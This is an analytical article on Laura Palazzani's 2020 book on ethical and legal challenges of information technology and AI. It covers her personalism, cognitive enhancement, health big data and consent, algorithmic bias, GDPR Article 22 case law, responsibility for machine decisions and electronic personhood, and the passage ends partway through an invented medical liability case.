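# Laura Palazzani's "Tecnologie dell'informazione e intelligenza artificiale. Sfide etiche al diritto" (2020)

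## The author, the book and its ethical approach

*Tecnologie dell'informazione e intelligenza artificiale. Sfide etiche al diritto* ("Information Technologies and Artificial Intelligence: Ethical Challenges to Law") is a 2020 book by the Italian legal philosopher Laura Palazzani, published by Studium in Rome. It covers the ethical and legal questions raised by digital communication, big data, robotics, artificial intelligence and cognitive enhancement. Big data are very large and varied collections of data that computers analyse to find patterns and make predictions. Cognitive enhancement is the use of drugs or devices to raise mental abilities beyond what health requires. Palazzani approaches these questions as a philosopher, with attention to practice and to the benefits and risks for people now and in the future.

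### The author

Palazzani is professor of philosophy of law at LUMSA, a Catholic university in Rome. According to her CV on LUMSA's *Laura Palazzani* page, she earned a philosophy degree at the Catholic University of the Sacred Heart in 1989 and was a visiting researcher in biomedical ethics at Georgetown University in 1991. From 1992 to 1996 she did a doctorate in bioethics in a faculty of medicine. She has taught legal philosophy at LUMSA since 2001 and has been a full professor there since 2004.

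Much of her career has run through committees that advise governments, and when the book appeared she sat on several at once:

| Body | What it does | Palazzani's role in 2020 | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Bioethics Committee (CNB) | Advises the Italian government and parliament on bioethics | Senior vice-president | Member 2002–2022 |
| European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies | Advises the president of the European Commission | Member, in the second of three terms | 2010–2023 |
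| UNESCO International Bioethics Committee | Prepares opinions on bioethics for worldwide reference | Member | 2016–2023 |
| Council of Europe steering committee on biomedicine and health | Discusses human-rights texts for the member states | Italy's official delegate | 2013–2025 |
| Pontifical Academy for Life | Vatican academy for bioethics | Corresponding member | From 2008; ordinary member from 2021 |

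She therefore took part in the debates she wrote about. In December 2020 she also spoke at a European Parliament hearing on artificial intelligence and medicine. Committee documents are a poor guide to her personal views, though, because they are the joint work of people who disagree. The Comitato Nazionale di Bioetica's *Sviluppi della robotica e della roboetica* (2017), for instance, had three coordinators from the committee: Palazzani, another legal philosopher, and the chief rabbi of Rome.

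### From bioethics to "techno-ethics"

The 2020 volume is the fourteenth of twenty books on LUMSA's list, and Palazzani came to its subject from medicine. Her *Dalla bio-etica alla tecno-etica* ("From Bioethics to Techno-ethics", 2017) is mostly about birth, death, care and experiments on human beings. Only its last chapter covers emerging technologies, with sections on big data in health, human enhancement and the ethics of robots. Palazzani (2019), *Innovation in Scientific Research and Emerging Technologies*, covers similar topics in English in 144 pages and adds the future of work. In 2020 she devoted a whole book to information technology and AI. She then returned to bioethics and law with *Biogiuridica* (2021) and to research ethics in 2025, while also writing articles on the regulation of AI.

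Palazzani mainly carries over one question from bioethics: is everything that science and technology make possible also morally permissible? She reduced bioethics to this question in *L'etica tra 'bio' e 'tecno'*, the opening chapter of the 2017 book. She placed the discipline between two extremes, the belief that humans may alter life without conditions and the refusal of any intervention. Neither the question nor this middle position depends on medicine.

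In Palazzani's account, ethics changes in both its object of study and its timing. Nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science are increasingly combined in projects that blur the line between organism and machine, so she suggested that ethics should perhaps replace the prefix "bio" with "techno". Ethicists traditionally judged a technology after its design or first use. Palazzani wanted ethical reflection to accompany each step of design, because innovation is now so fast that such reflection would otherwise always come too late.

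### Four fields of questions

According to the publisher's description, the 2020 book covers four fields. The first is the digital revolution, with its risks to personal and interpersonal identity, false news, digital dependence, surveillance and unequal access. The second is big data, including the data's quality and ownership, whether people should share or donate them, and what happens to privacy, justice and the transparency of algorithms. The third is robotics and artificial intelligence, which raise questions of dignity ("human and post-human"), autonomy, responsibility and justice when machines replace people or work with them, above all in employment. The fourth is cognitive enhancement, which raises the question of what human limits and vulnerability mean, and what it would mean to overcome them.

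An article by Palazzani in *Le tecnologie emergenti* helps explain why a legal philosopher would care about identity and dependence, which may seem closer to psychology than to law. She described a class of "intimate" technologies, which are near us, among us, on us and in us, and which can influence thoughts, emotions and behaviour without entering the body. One of her examples is "persuasive technology", intelligent systems that can move people to change how they act. Informed consent, the well-tried safeguard in medical ethics against invasion of the body, fits this kind of influence badly. A patient can refuse an injection, but a system that influences habits through daily use offers no comparable moment of refusal, and a person who has become dependent on it is in a weak position to refuse at all.

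The description lists problems but no solutions. Palazzani argued for her own positions on the person and on enhancement in other works, some published long before this book and one a year after it.

### "Critical" ethics

According to the description, the four fields require a "critical" ethics, which compares arguments in a pluralist setting, followed by innovation in law and a search for forms of governance. Governance here means the laws, guidelines, committees and procedures by which a society steers a technology. The description of the 2017 book, from a different publisher, has almost the same sentence, so Palazzani's method was already established and was not devised for AI.

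The 2017 book also shows how the method works. In its second chapter, Palazzani went through seven ethical theories, from libertarian and utilitarian ethics to the ethics of virtue and of care. For the first theories she examined, she stated the premises, explained whom each theory protects and then raised objections. She thought a book of moral recipes was not enough, because duties restrict freedom, and people who do not know the reasons for a duty will feel it as a cold imposition from outside.

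Palazzani's treatment of libertarian bioethics is typical of her approach. Its main representative is the American philosopher H. Tristram Engelhardt, who held that people with different moral outlooks are "moral strangers" and can agree only on procedures such as permission and informed consent. Palazzani objected that if reason cannot know moral truth, self-determination has no better claim than any other principle, and that if self-determination is a moral truth, reason can know at least one. She added that when two free wills conflict, the stronger one prevails, and that the theory gives no firm protection to people who cannot yet choose or no longer can. Her dilemma is weaker than it looks, because Engelhardt can reply that consent is merely what remains when people who disagree decide against violence, not a moral truth. Palazzani's own summary of the theory contains that reply. Her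 point about unequal strength is harder to answer and matters more for law.

Palazzani's comparison of ethical theories favours personalism, her own tradition. In *Bioetiche a confronto*, the first chapter of her *Biogiuridica* (2021), the accounts of libertarian and utilitarian ethics both end with objections, while the account of personalism ends with its variants and has no list of objections.

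### The person and human dignity

The version of personalism that Palazzani defends starts from Boethius's sixth-century definition, later adopted by Thomas Aquinas, of a person as an individual substance of a rational nature. Because the definition refers to a being's nature, Palazzani counts every living human organism as a person, whatever it can do at the moment. It follows, as the 2021 chapter makes explicit, that an embryo is already a person, that someone in a coma or with dementia is still one, and that nobody is a person to a greater or lesser degree.

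Human dignity follows from this. It is the worth every person has, and nobody may trade it for efficiency or other gains. Palazzani insists that others recognise this worth rather than confer it, so they cannot withdraw it. A person has no price and is an end in himself or herself.

The rival view is functionalism, which ties personhood to an ability such as feeling pleasure and pain, being conscious of oneself or making moral choices. In *Lo statuto giuridico dell'embrione umano*, an article on the legal status of the embryo, Palazzani argued against this view that thinking and willing are always the acts of someone, so the subject must exist before the function and cannot be created by it. In the later chapter she added that if personhood depended on exercising a function, an adult under anaesthesia would temporarily not be a person.

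Neither argument is conclusive. Every thought has a thinker, but this does not prove that an organism which has never had a thought is already a person. To show that it is, Palazzani needs the further premise that nature contains purposes which we can discover by reason and which should guide how we act. Many philosophers reject this premise, usually citing David Hume's point that no "ought" follows from an "is". A functionalist can answer the argument about the sleeper by saying that, unlike an embryo, a sleeping adult still has memories, plans and abilities and has only stopped using them for a while.

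Palazzani has several replies to the question of whether an ethics with such a foundation can persuade people who do not share it. She maintains that the theory appeals to reason, not revelation, and she thinks the labels "Catholic" and "secular", which have dominated Italian bioethics, are ambiguous and deepen the division between the two camps. She also points to other ways of reaching a similar conclusion. Someone who doubts whether an embryo is a person may still choose the safer course and protect it. Someone who prefers not to use the concept of the person may rely on the golden rule, because every human being is similar to us. Kantian, dialogical and hermeneutic forms of personalism share the respect for persons but justify it differently and sometimes draw other practical conclusions.

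Palazzani's most general reply concerns pluralism. In an older essay, *Diritto e morale di fronte alla protezione della vita umana*, she accepted that modern societies contain many moralities but denied that these are irreconcilable. She argued that plurality makes sense only among people who talk to one another, and that people who talk recognise each other as equals in search of some common truth. Her *Diritto, etica e religione* (2009) defines law as the rules of collective conduct that secure social coexistence, and ethics as reflection on values and conduct with a view to the good. Law has the modest role of giving people a "cold" minimum of equal protection, while the "warm" maximum of love and solidarity is left to morality and religion.

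This division of labour is attractive, but in the disputed cases it assumes what it should prove. The participants in the debate all want peaceful coexistence among equals but disagree about who the equals are, and an appeal to coexistence cannot settle that.

The dispute over who counts as a person matters little for most of the 2020 book's subjects. The people whom employers, insurers and platforms sort by computer are nearly all persons on every theory in the debate. A utilitarian, a Kantian and a Thomist can all object when a firm treats a job applicant only as data, even if they disagree about embryos. Palazzani's definition of a person as a living human being does matter in a few places. It gives firm protection to small children and to people with dementia, whose consent means little. In the essay on law and morality, she noted that for some contract theorists even an artificial intelligence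 or a robot could be an autonomous subject, and she counted this among the signs that ethics had stopped tying protection to human life. Her definition excludes machines however well they reason, while a functionalist has to leave open whether a machine could be a person.

### Cognitive enhancement and human limits

Palazzani relies most on her idea of human nature when she discusses enhancement, which she defines as an increase or improvement of capacities that the individual or society desires, "beyond" therapy. Physical and genetic enhancement raise similar issues, but cognitive enhancement, which aims at intelligence, memory or emotion, most directly affects a person's identity.

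Palazzani sets out the case for enhancement at length. Its supporters, among them the British philosopher John Harris, see no difference in principle between enhancement and practices that everyone accepts. Vaccines strengthen a healthy body, glasses and telescopes improve sight, training builds muscle and schooling builds intelligence. They argue that a drug or an implant would achieve the same sort of result faster, and that its user would remain free to decide what to do with the new ability. Libertarians conclude from this that people have a right to improve themselves. Some utilitarians go further and speak of a duty, since deliberate choice could quickly do for humanity what natural selection took millions of years to do.

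On the other side are writers such as Francis Fukuyama, Jürgen Habermas and Michael Sandel, who fear for human nature, freedom or equality. Palazzani is closer to them but does not fully share their position. Valeria Sala (2016), reviewing Palazzani's 2015 book on enhancement, *Il potenziamento umano. Tecnoscienza, etica e diritto*, described a position critical of both blind trust in technology and rigid obstruction. Palazzani accepts that human beings strive to improve. In her view, the wish for perfection remains human as long as it stays within the human condition and its sense of limit, and awareness of our limits is what makes us exert ourselves. In the article on emerging technologies, she therefore contrasts enhancement with achievement, and the biotechnological shortcut with the personal virtues.

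The appeal to limits is the weaker half of this argument. A legislator could not identify the limits of "the human condition", and reading glasses extended them long ago. The contrast with achievement is stronger, since a student who learns a language gains more than the result, but it counts only against enhancements that replace effort. A drug that let the student concentrate for longer would not replace the effort of learning.

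Palazzani's social argument is stronger and requires no theory of human nature. She warns that in a competitive society that prizes efficiency, the pursuit of perfection can exclude those who are weak and erode the sense that solidarity is a duty. Once some employees take a drug to work longer hours, their colleagues have a reason to do the same, and those who cannot or will not take it fall behind. Sala wants regulation to respect principles including physical integrity, informed freedom, justice, cooperation and the primacy of the human being over scientific progress. The hard case for a legislator is an employee who knows all the risks and consents in writing, but takes the drug only because everyone else in the office does.

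## Privacy, data and algorithmic decisions

Weak consent is a central problem of big data, the second of the four fields in the publisher's description of the book. Someone who accepts an app's terms because there is no other way to use it consents only weakly, as does an employee who takes a drug because the whole office takes it.

Palazzani set out her positions on big data in medicine a year after the book, in the article *AI and health* (2021), which draws on ideas from two committee documents. The first is the CNB's opinion *Tecnologie dell'informazione e della comunicazione e big data* (2016). Committee member Rosaria Conte drafted it, and four colleagues, including Palazzani, completed it after Conte's death. The second is the *Report of the IBC on Big Data and Health* (2017) by UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee, of which Palazzani was also a member.

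### Five separate issues

Data quality is the degree to which data are accurate and complete and measure what they are supposed to measure. Having a lot of data does not guarantee quality. Patients, doctors and software can introduce errors, such as incomplete records or misclassified cases. The CNB listed possible untruth among the typical properties of big data, because often nobody checks the sources. Palazzani adds that hospitals must record and classify information in the same way before anyone can combine their data.

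Ownership concerns who controls data and who may profit from them. UNESCO's committee held that personal data belong to the person they come from, but it found ownership a poor framework for big data, since researchers link many databases and only a few companies and institutions have the resources to analyse them. It preferred "custodianship", in which those who hold the data must keep them safe and share the benefits. People could then share or donate their data for the common good. "Donation" is an awkward word for this because people do not part with data as they do with money. Donated data still describe the donor, and genetic data also describe relatives who did not donate.

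Palazzani also treats health data as a possible common good. She would allow sharing only for research, not for commercial use, and wants clinically relevant results returned to participants. This restriction to research is hard to apply because, as the CNB had already conceded, the line between scientific and market research is blurred. The CNB gave the example of PatientsLikeMe, a platform for patients that mixes the two. Companies also develop most new drugs, so a strict ban on commercial use would rule out much of the research Palazzani wants to encourage.

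Privacy used to mean mainly control over identifying information. The CNB extended it to private life as a whole, including behaviour, feelings and movements. Palazzani describes technologies as increasingly "opaque" and their users as increasingly "transparent". Removing names no longer protects people reliably, because anyone who combines enough sources may be able to identify them again. Palazzani considers fully anonymous data useless for medical research. As a compromise, she accepts pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes that authorised people can reverse, but she admits that the risk of identification remains.

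In insurance, this can turn into surveillance. Some insurers offer lower premiums to customers who regularly send in data about their exercise and diet. UNESCO's committee expected such schemes to disadvantage people who do not want to share their data, people who cannot walk 10,000 steps a day because of illness or disability, and people with a different idea of a healthy life, such as those who meditate every morning. The CNB saw a hidden form of control here and asked who defines the "best" behaviour.

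Transparency means that affected people can learn that a system was used, what data it used, and why it gave its result. The CNB wanted search engines to publish every factor in their rankings. In September 2016 it searched Google for the Italian words for "vaccine" and "autism". Five of the first ten sites rejected the supposed link between the two, but three anti-vaccination sites came second, third and fourth. Publishing the ranking formula would have explained why those three sites ranked so high, but it would not have corrected their claims.

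Justice concerns who receives the benefits of a system and who bears its errors. The CNB warned of "two-speed" medicine, fast for people with the new technologies and slow for everyone else. Privacy rules do not solve this problem. As UNESCO's committee noted, an algorithm can sort people by area or ethnic background without personal data about each of them, and the result also affects members of the group who never contributed any data. Fasan (2024), in *Intelligenza artificiale e costituzionalismo contemporaneo*, also discusses unexplainable decisions under the constitutional principle of transparency and biased ones under equality. These problems need different remedies. An explanation helps a person contest a decision, but only comparing groups shows whether the system treats one of them worse.

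### Consent to unknown uses

In ordinary medicine, a doctor describes a particular treatment or study, the patient can ask questions, and the doctor can check that the patient has understood. This process fails when data are reused. A researcher who collects blood samples for a diabetes study cannot say what another team will want to do with the data in ten years, so the patient cannot agree to a specific use.

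Online consent has further weaknesses. The CNB observed that users sign long contracts in a hurry and that no one checks whether they have understood them. It did not think more requests for consent would help, since people have learned from cookie notices to click without reading. It also doubted that users are completely free when they must either hand over their data or give up a social network.

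Palazzani wants to keep consent but make it "broad, flexible and dynamic". Broad consent covers an area of research instead of a single project. With dynamic consent, participants learn about each new use of their data, for instance through a website, and can withdraw from the uses they reject. The CNB had suggested that, at a minimum, people should know who acquires their data and why, be able to exclude fields such as military research, and be able to leave later and have their data deleted from that point on.

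Palazzani goes further than the committees on the scope of consent. She would let patients extend their first consent to all trials on the same disease, or even to any clinical trial, provided that an ethics committee reviews it. The CNB had ruled out "blind" consent to any research, and UNESCO's committee had distinguished broad consent from consent without conditions. Her widest version comes close to what both rejected, and it leaves most of the protection to the ethics committee. She also describes consent in the age of AI as critical awareness of the limits of privacy, but awareness differs from permission, since a patient may know that strangers will reuse her records and still object.

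Palazzani largely accepts the main objection to strict consent, which is that it blocks useful research. She gives the example of the coronavirus. Patients who gave data before the pandemic could not have agreed to research on a disease that nobody knew about. Finocchiaro and Greco (2024), in *Trattamento di dati sanitari per la ricerca scientifica*, count both the duty to fix a purpose in advance and the need to obtain consent among the obstacles to health research. Strict consent can also bias the data. If older or poorer patients answer fewer requests, the database will underrepresent them, even though researchers have respected every individual choice.

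This is a good argument against asking for new consent each time, but not against all control. Alessandro Mantelero, a scholar of data protection, proposed a different set of rules for big data, with impact assessments, closer supervision by data protection authorities and a right to opt out. UNESCO's committee would allow reuse without new consent under six conditions:

- the reuse has a basis in law;
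- a research ethics committee has evaluated it;
- technical measures keep personal data from researchers and third parties;
- the research serves an overriding public interest;
- asking for consent again is not feasible;
- the original collection was ethical and legal.

European law has since moved in this direction. The 2025 regulation on the European Health Data Space includes rules on reusing health records for research. Faillace's *Prospettive civilistiche in ordine agli spazi di condivisione dei dati sanitari* describes a shift from prioritising consent to prioritising the public interest, in which a public body authorises reuse and patients can opt out. This suits research better than Palazzani's extended consent and is also more honest, because it does not treat a patient's earlier consent as agreement to a new use. However, the opt-out protects only patients who know about it.

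### From data to decision

An algorithmic decision is a decision about a person that a computer system makes, or largely determines, from data. For example, a hospital might use software to choose which patients with chest pain see a specialist first.

Algorithmic diagnosis starts with records of earlier patients. Some diagnoses in those records will be wrong, and some groups may hardly appear. Palazzani warns that patients from groups missing from the data run a greater risk of misdiagnosis and wrong treatment.

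Developers then use these records to build a model, a set of calculations that links features of a patient to an outcome. They have to choose the outcome, and a bad choice introduces bias even when every record is correct. If they use past spending as a measure of illness, patients who could not get care will look healthy. The model also finds correlations, which people can mistake for causes, and it may fail in conditions unlike those in which the hospital collected the data. It may also be opaque, combining so many calculations that even its programmers cannot reconstruct how it reached a result.

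For each new patient, the model produces a score, say from 0 to 100. The score is based on what usually happened to similar people, so it can be reasonable and still wrong about this patient. Someone at the hospital must also set a threshold. If the threshold is 70, a patient who scores 69 waits, even though the one-point difference may be meaningless.

Palazzani points out that a doctor who does not know the reasons for a score can neither confirm it nor reasonably reject it. A wrong score may also distort future data. If it leads to a patient being sent home without a diagnosis, the data used for the next version of the model may record the case as a success.

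A numerical illustration, not taken from the book, shows how bias can go unnoticed. A diagnostic tool examines 1,000 patients, 900 from one group and 100 from another:

| | Patients | Error rate | Wrong results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger group | 900 | 5% | 45 |
| Smaller group | 100 | 20% | 20 |
| All patients | 1,000 | 6.5% | 65 |

A manufacturer could truthfully advertise an error rate of 6.5%, but a patient in the smaller group is four times as likely to get a wrong result as one in the larger group. An update could widen this gap while seeming to improve the tool. If the error rate fell to 4% in the larger group and rose to 25% in the smaller one, total errors would fall from 65 to 61.

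Finding this gap requires recording which group each patient belongs to. Privacy rules protect traits such as ethnicity most strictly, so a hospital that collects as little data as possible may be unable to find out whether it discriminates. Equal error rates are not enough as a goal, because the tool would also meet that goal if it failed 20% of the time for everyone. Palazzani's remedy, more inclusive and regularly updated data, is better because it aims to reduce errors for the group that fares worse.

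### Article 22 and credit scoring

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Examples in the regulation's preamble include the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without human intervention.

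The right has three exceptions. A fully automated decision is lawful if it is necessary for a contract, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. The conditions are stricter for health data. Palazzani criticises the consent exception because people may find it convenient to leave the decision to the machine. Her criticism is fair but incomplete, because people who consent can still demand human intervention, state their view and contest the decision. The bigger problem is again that an applicant who needs a loan is hardly free to refuse.

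The word "solely" in Article 22 of the GDPR seemed to leave a large gap. A credit agency could say it only calculated a score, and a bank could say its own staff made the decision. The Court of Justice of the EU largely closed this gap in December 2023, when it ruled in a case about the German credit agency Schufa that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Article 22 still does not cover a score that is only one of several factors a person seriously considers.

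A second ruling, in February 2025, concerned a customer whom an Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a contract for 10 euros a month because of an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a commentary on the case, reports that her credit score was nevertheless good. According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the press release on the judgment, the Court of Justice of the European Union said that the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision. The Court based this right to an explanation on Article 15 of the GDPR, which gives people access to information about the logic of such decisions.

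The agency has to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, but it does not have to disclose the algorithm. The Swiss banking law centre CDBF noted in its summary of the case that if the agency claims a trade secret, it must give the information to the authority or court, which weighs the interests on both sides. This is a sensible compromise, since the customer could not have learned from a page of formulas why she was refused.

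### Accurate models that are hard to explain

Palazzani asks for a right to an explanation only as far as one is possible. Patients should receive an understandable, non-technical description of the steps that led to a result, and where this is impossible, doctors and patients should at least know that the system is opaque. She acknowledges that some experts consider even this duty impossible to fulfil. Their objection has merit, because if the most accurate model combines thousands of features, any short explanation will leave most of them out, and banning such models could force hospitals to use worse ones.

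One reply is that developers often don't have to choose between accuracy and explanation. Palazzani cites the American computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who in 2019 urged developers to use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain opaque ones afterwards. Rudin argued that simple models often predict about as well as opaque ones when the data consist of meaningful, well-structured features, such as income or past payments. Her argument applies better to credit scores than to X-ray images, where a single pixel means nothing by itself.

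The 2025 judgment offers another reply, because it does not require a full account of the calculation. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far different personal data would have changed the result. An agency can work this out even for an opaque model by changing one input at a time and rerunning it. The customer might then learn that the agency had an old address for her and correct it. But this would not show that an address is a fair basis for refusing anyone a phone contract.

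In medicine, Pucella (2025) asks whether doctors must explain to patients how the algorithms work, in *I nodi del consenso "informato" nell'era dell'Intelligenza artificiale*. Draft guidelines from MED-ICAiL, a research project on AI and medical consent, give medical staff a checklist and suggested wording for the conversation with the patient (*Linee guida operative. Informazione al paziente e raccolta del consenso informato*, 2026). For most patients, how often the software is wrong for people like them and whether the doctor agrees with it matter more than how it analyses a scan.

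Controlled trials can supply the error rates, and Palazzani wants AI tools to undergo them as drugs do. Doctors already prescribe paracetamol without fully understanding how it works, because trials have shown that it is effective. Good results in every group of patients can therefore make up for a partial explanation of how a diagnostic tool works. Good results are not enough when a bank refuses a loan, because an applicant who wants to contest the refusal needs to know the reasons in her own case. A bank that cannot give those reasons should use a simpler model, even if that model predicts defaults slightly less well.

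## Responsibility and human control

A loan applicant who is refused needs an explanation and someone who will answer for the decision. The publisher's description of *Tecnologie dell'informazione e intelligenza artificiale. Sfide etiche al diritto* lists responsibility among the book's subjects, along with machines that replace people or work with them, but contains no argument about any of these. Palazzani argued for her own views in a 2021 article on AI and health and in a 2023 chapter. She also worked on two committee opinions that cover jobs and medicine in more detail.

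### Replacement and interaction

In their 2017 opinion on robotics, the Comitato Nazionale di Bioetica and the national biosafety committee (CNBBSV) sorted machines by whether they can move and whether they have cognitive abilities:

| | Without cognitive abilities | With cognitive abilities |
|---|---|---|
| **Can move** | Mechanical and household robots, which make the people guiding them more productive | Humanoids and autonomous machines, which replace people in routine or dangerous work |
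| **Cannot move** | Televisions, radios and telephones, which people use for entertainment and communication | Smartphones, supercomputers and cloud services, which help people design, calculate and write, and replace them in routine mental work |

Most of what people now call AI belongs in the last category, machines that both help people and replace them. Software that reads scans, for example, helps the radiologists a hospital already employs, but it also means the hospital hires fewer of them. The distinction between helping and replacing therefore works better for tasks than for machines.

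Palazzani welcomes the automation of repetitive, boring, dangerous or strenuous work, but wants decisions and personal relationships to stay with people. She writes that machines should "complete" human actions, not "compete" with them. She is strictest about decisions on surgical priority, access to intensive care, triage and the end of life, which she wants made through transparent human reasoning. The European Parliament's *Norme di diritto civile sulla robotica* (2017), a resolution on civil-law rules for robots, expresses the same preference for machines that supplement human abilities.

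On employment, Parliament expected low-skilled jobs in labour-intensive sectors to be the most exposed. AI has since come to be used in programming, translation and legal drafting, so many exposed jobs now require a degree. The committees came closer to predicting this in the Comitato Nazionale per la Bioetica's *Intelligenza artificiale e medicina* (2020). They warned that hospitals would find it harder and more expensive to retrain staff than to create posts for people who already understand AI, and that workers who could not learn the new skills would face a new form of discrimination.

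The committees hoped that automation would give doctors more time for patients, but this depends on who controls doctors' schedules. The philosophers Robert Sparrow and Joshua Hatherley, whom the committees cite on another point, argued that hospitals under financial pressure would probably use the time to treat more patients. Routine work also trains junior doctors, who learn to recognise unusual scans by looking at hundreds of ordinary ones. If a hospital automates all the routine cases, it may later have nobody able to check the machine.

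### From autonomy to responsibility

Palazzani's argument for human responsibility has four steps:

1. Only a being that can give itself a moral norm and act on it can be responsible.
2. Machines cannot do this.
3. Responsibility for what machines do therefore stays with people.
4. Those people must keep real control over the machines.

In the 2021 article she states the first step in terms of autonomy, which she defines as the capacity to act in accordance with values. In this ethical sense only a human being is "autonomous", though a machine may be "automatic". She takes the link to responsibility from a 2018 statement in which the European Group on Ethics wrote that humans should "ultimately remain in control, and thus be morally responsible". This link fits ordinary moral practice, in which we excuse people who could not have known what they were doing or had no choice.

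The 2021 article supports the second step with little more than a list of human abilities, such as intuition, empathy and self-awareness. Palazzani later gave reasons in "Cosa resta dell'umano nell'epoca dell'IA" ("What Remains of the Human in the Age of AI"), her chapter in the Consulta Scientifica del Cortile dei Gentili's *Intelligenza artificiale* (2023). A machine, she argues, has no awareness of itself and no identity that lasts as its features change. It lacks the emotions that influence human decisions. It connects symbols by rules without understanding their meaning, and understanding it may require experiences such as suffering, desire and touch. It solves tasks that people set but has no motive to set its own. It also cannot perceive itself as an "I" whom others recognise as a "you".

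Some of these points have held up better than others since 2020. Language models now translate, summarise and explain texts so well that the claim about meaning depends almost entirely on the appeal to lived experience. AI agents, programs that take many actions on their own to pursue a goal, divide that goal into tasks, though a person still supplies it. Palazzani qualifies several claims with "today" or "at the moment", and adds that the difference between human and machine exists now as a fact and must remain as a principle. That principle is a decision about what engineers should build, and the current shortcomings of machines cannot justify it.

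The chapter is also hard to reconcile with her concept of the person. Palazzani writes that only humans have intrinsic dignity because only they can recognise their duties to others. Newborns and people with advanced dementia cannot do this, yet she counts them as persons regardless of their abilities. She could reply that the ability belongs to human nature even when an individual lacks it, but then her argument depends on human nature, and the comparison with machines adds little.

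People with very different views of the mind can agree that blaming a program would be pointless because, as far as anyone can tell, it loses nothing when punished and cannot regret what it did.

The third step is the weak one. If a machine cannot be responsible, it does not follow that a person is, just as nobody is to blame for an earthquake. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias coined the term "responsibility gap" for cases in which a learning machine causes harm and no person seems to have had enough knowledge or control to deserve blame. Palazzani's statement that a machine cannot obscure human agency rules out such cases without showing that they never occur.

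Treating her fourth step as a condition can repair the argument. A society that wants someone to answer for a machine's decisions must make sure that person can understand, correct, refuse or stop them. Palazzani calls this "meaningful human control", an expression from the debate on autonomous weapons. It describes control that institutions should provide, though a hospital or a bank can fail to provide it.

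### Electronic persons

According to the European Parliament, existing liability rules worked when a victim could trace the harm to a particular person who could have foreseen and avoided it, but a robot that learns from its own experience may do something nobody foresaw. The 1985 directive on defective products required the victim to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them. Parliament thought the directive insufficient and asked the European Commission to consider remedies including compulsory insurance, a compensation fund and, in the long run, a legal status for the most advanced robots as "electronic persons" liable for the damage they cause.

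In an interview with the European Parliament (2017), Mady Delvaux, who steered the resolution through Parliament, linked this limited personality mainly to compensation and compared it to that of companies. Opening the debate in the European Parliament (2017), she stressed that robots are not human beings and would not be treated as such.

Palazzani rejects the idea of an electronic person outright. In the 2021 article she writes that only humans can be persons or moral and legal subjects. In the 2023 chapter she traces the idea to the philosophical errors of reducing human beings to parts that technology could replace, counting only functions, and separating the mind from the body.

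Her first objection is too broad as a statement about law, because companies own property, sign contracts and pay damages, though nobody thinks they have minds. Her second objection applies to people who believe that machines could be our equals, but Delvaux didn't need to believe this to propose a way of compensating victims.

A better objection is financial. A company has shareholders who put in capital and directors who make decisions, whereas a robot would have only the money its maker or owner gave it. A manufacturer could put 50,000 euros in a robot's account and leave a patient with 500,000 euros in damages to sue the robot. Compulsory insurance would pay the patient without letting the manufacturer limit its liability this way. Palazzani's conclusion is therefore right, and a reader can accept it without sharing her view of what a person is.

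The EU institutions later dropped the idea and changed product liability law instead. A 2024 directive treats software as a product and allows courts to presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. It covers products that come onto the market from 9 December 2026. This narrows the gap in compensation but doesn't settle who is to blame, because a manufacturer can owe damages without having done anything wrong.

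### The 2020 opinion on medicine

Prime Minister Giuseppe Conte, who visited the CNB in September 2019, requested the opinion on AI in medicine. Palazzani was one of seven coordinators of the joint working group, and the foreword credits her with editing the text. Every CNB member present voted for it on 29 May 2020, and the biosafety committee followed a week later. Although the opinion is a joint text, several passages reappear almost word for word in the article she signed alone in 2021, including the central rule that AI only advises and the doctor always makes the final decision.

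The Comitato Nazionale per la Bioetica combined this rule with another, that hospitals should accept an AI system only if controlled studies show that it performs better than doctors. The two rules can conflict. Suppose that software misreads 50 of 1,000 scans and a doctor working alone misreads 100. The doctor then checks the software's readings, correcting 20 mistakes but overruling 30 correct readings. The patients receive 60 wrong results, ten more than if she had left the software alone. If she had overruled only 10 correct readings, there would have been 40 wrong results.

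Giving the doctor the final decision thus improves accuracy only if she can tell the software's mistakes from correct results that surprise her. The committees wanted studies that compare AI with competent doctors who decide without it. Such studies would miss the effect of supervision, which can be measured only by including a third group, doctors who use the software. Patients also benefit from having a doctor decide because they can question her, tell her what the software has left out and ask for a different treatment. But they should know if this leads to more errors.

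The committees also noticed a commercial risk. Software developers can change which values count as normal, and a small change in a blood-test threshold creates a market for a drug among healthy people. Software can also favour one class of drugs over an equivalent one, or recommend expensive equipment where something cheaper would do. A doctor who sees only the recommendation cannot easily detect this, so the seller may in effect make the choice even when the doctor formally has the final say.

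On liability, the opinion lists the designer, the software seller, the owner, the doctor and third parties without dividing responsibility among them. The committees observed that every link in this chain has its weak point, and wanted patients to be able to claim directly against each party. For programmers and others who have no contract with the patient, they looked to "liability from social contact", an Italian judge-made category that treats a professional relationship somewhat like a contract. This would help patients, because the professional has to prove that she took care. The choice was curious, because it would have put programmers who never met the patient under stricter rules than most doctors employed by hospitals. A 2017 law had already moved those doctors out of the category, so patients must prove the doctor's fault, while the hospital remains liable under contract rules.

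Under the training proposals, doctors would study AI at medical school and in continuing education, and engineers would take courses in ethics. The most practical idea is in a footnote about aviation. Automated assistance can make pilots less attentive, so airlines frequently train them on simulators, but doctors have no routine equivalent.

Finally, patients should be told the benefits and risks of the system and whether they are taking part in an experiment. The consent form should state whether a diagnosis or treatment comes from a machine alone and, if a person supervises the machine, how far that supervision extends. Patients who resist the technology should have an alternative. The committees admitted that consent might rest more on trust in the doctor than on understanding. The statement about supervision is therefore especially important, because a patient who trusts her doctor assumes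 that the doctor has checked the machine's output.

### A wrong recommendation

An invented case shows how responsibility might be shared. A 52-year-old woman comes to an emergency department with nausea and back pain. Software estimates her risk of a heart attack at 20%. The doctor sends her home, and she has a heart attack that night.

| | What they knew | What they could have changed |
|---|---|---|
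| **Designer** | Women made up a fifth of the training records, and the software missed more heart attacks among them | Collect more records, show a warning with women's scores, or delay the sale |
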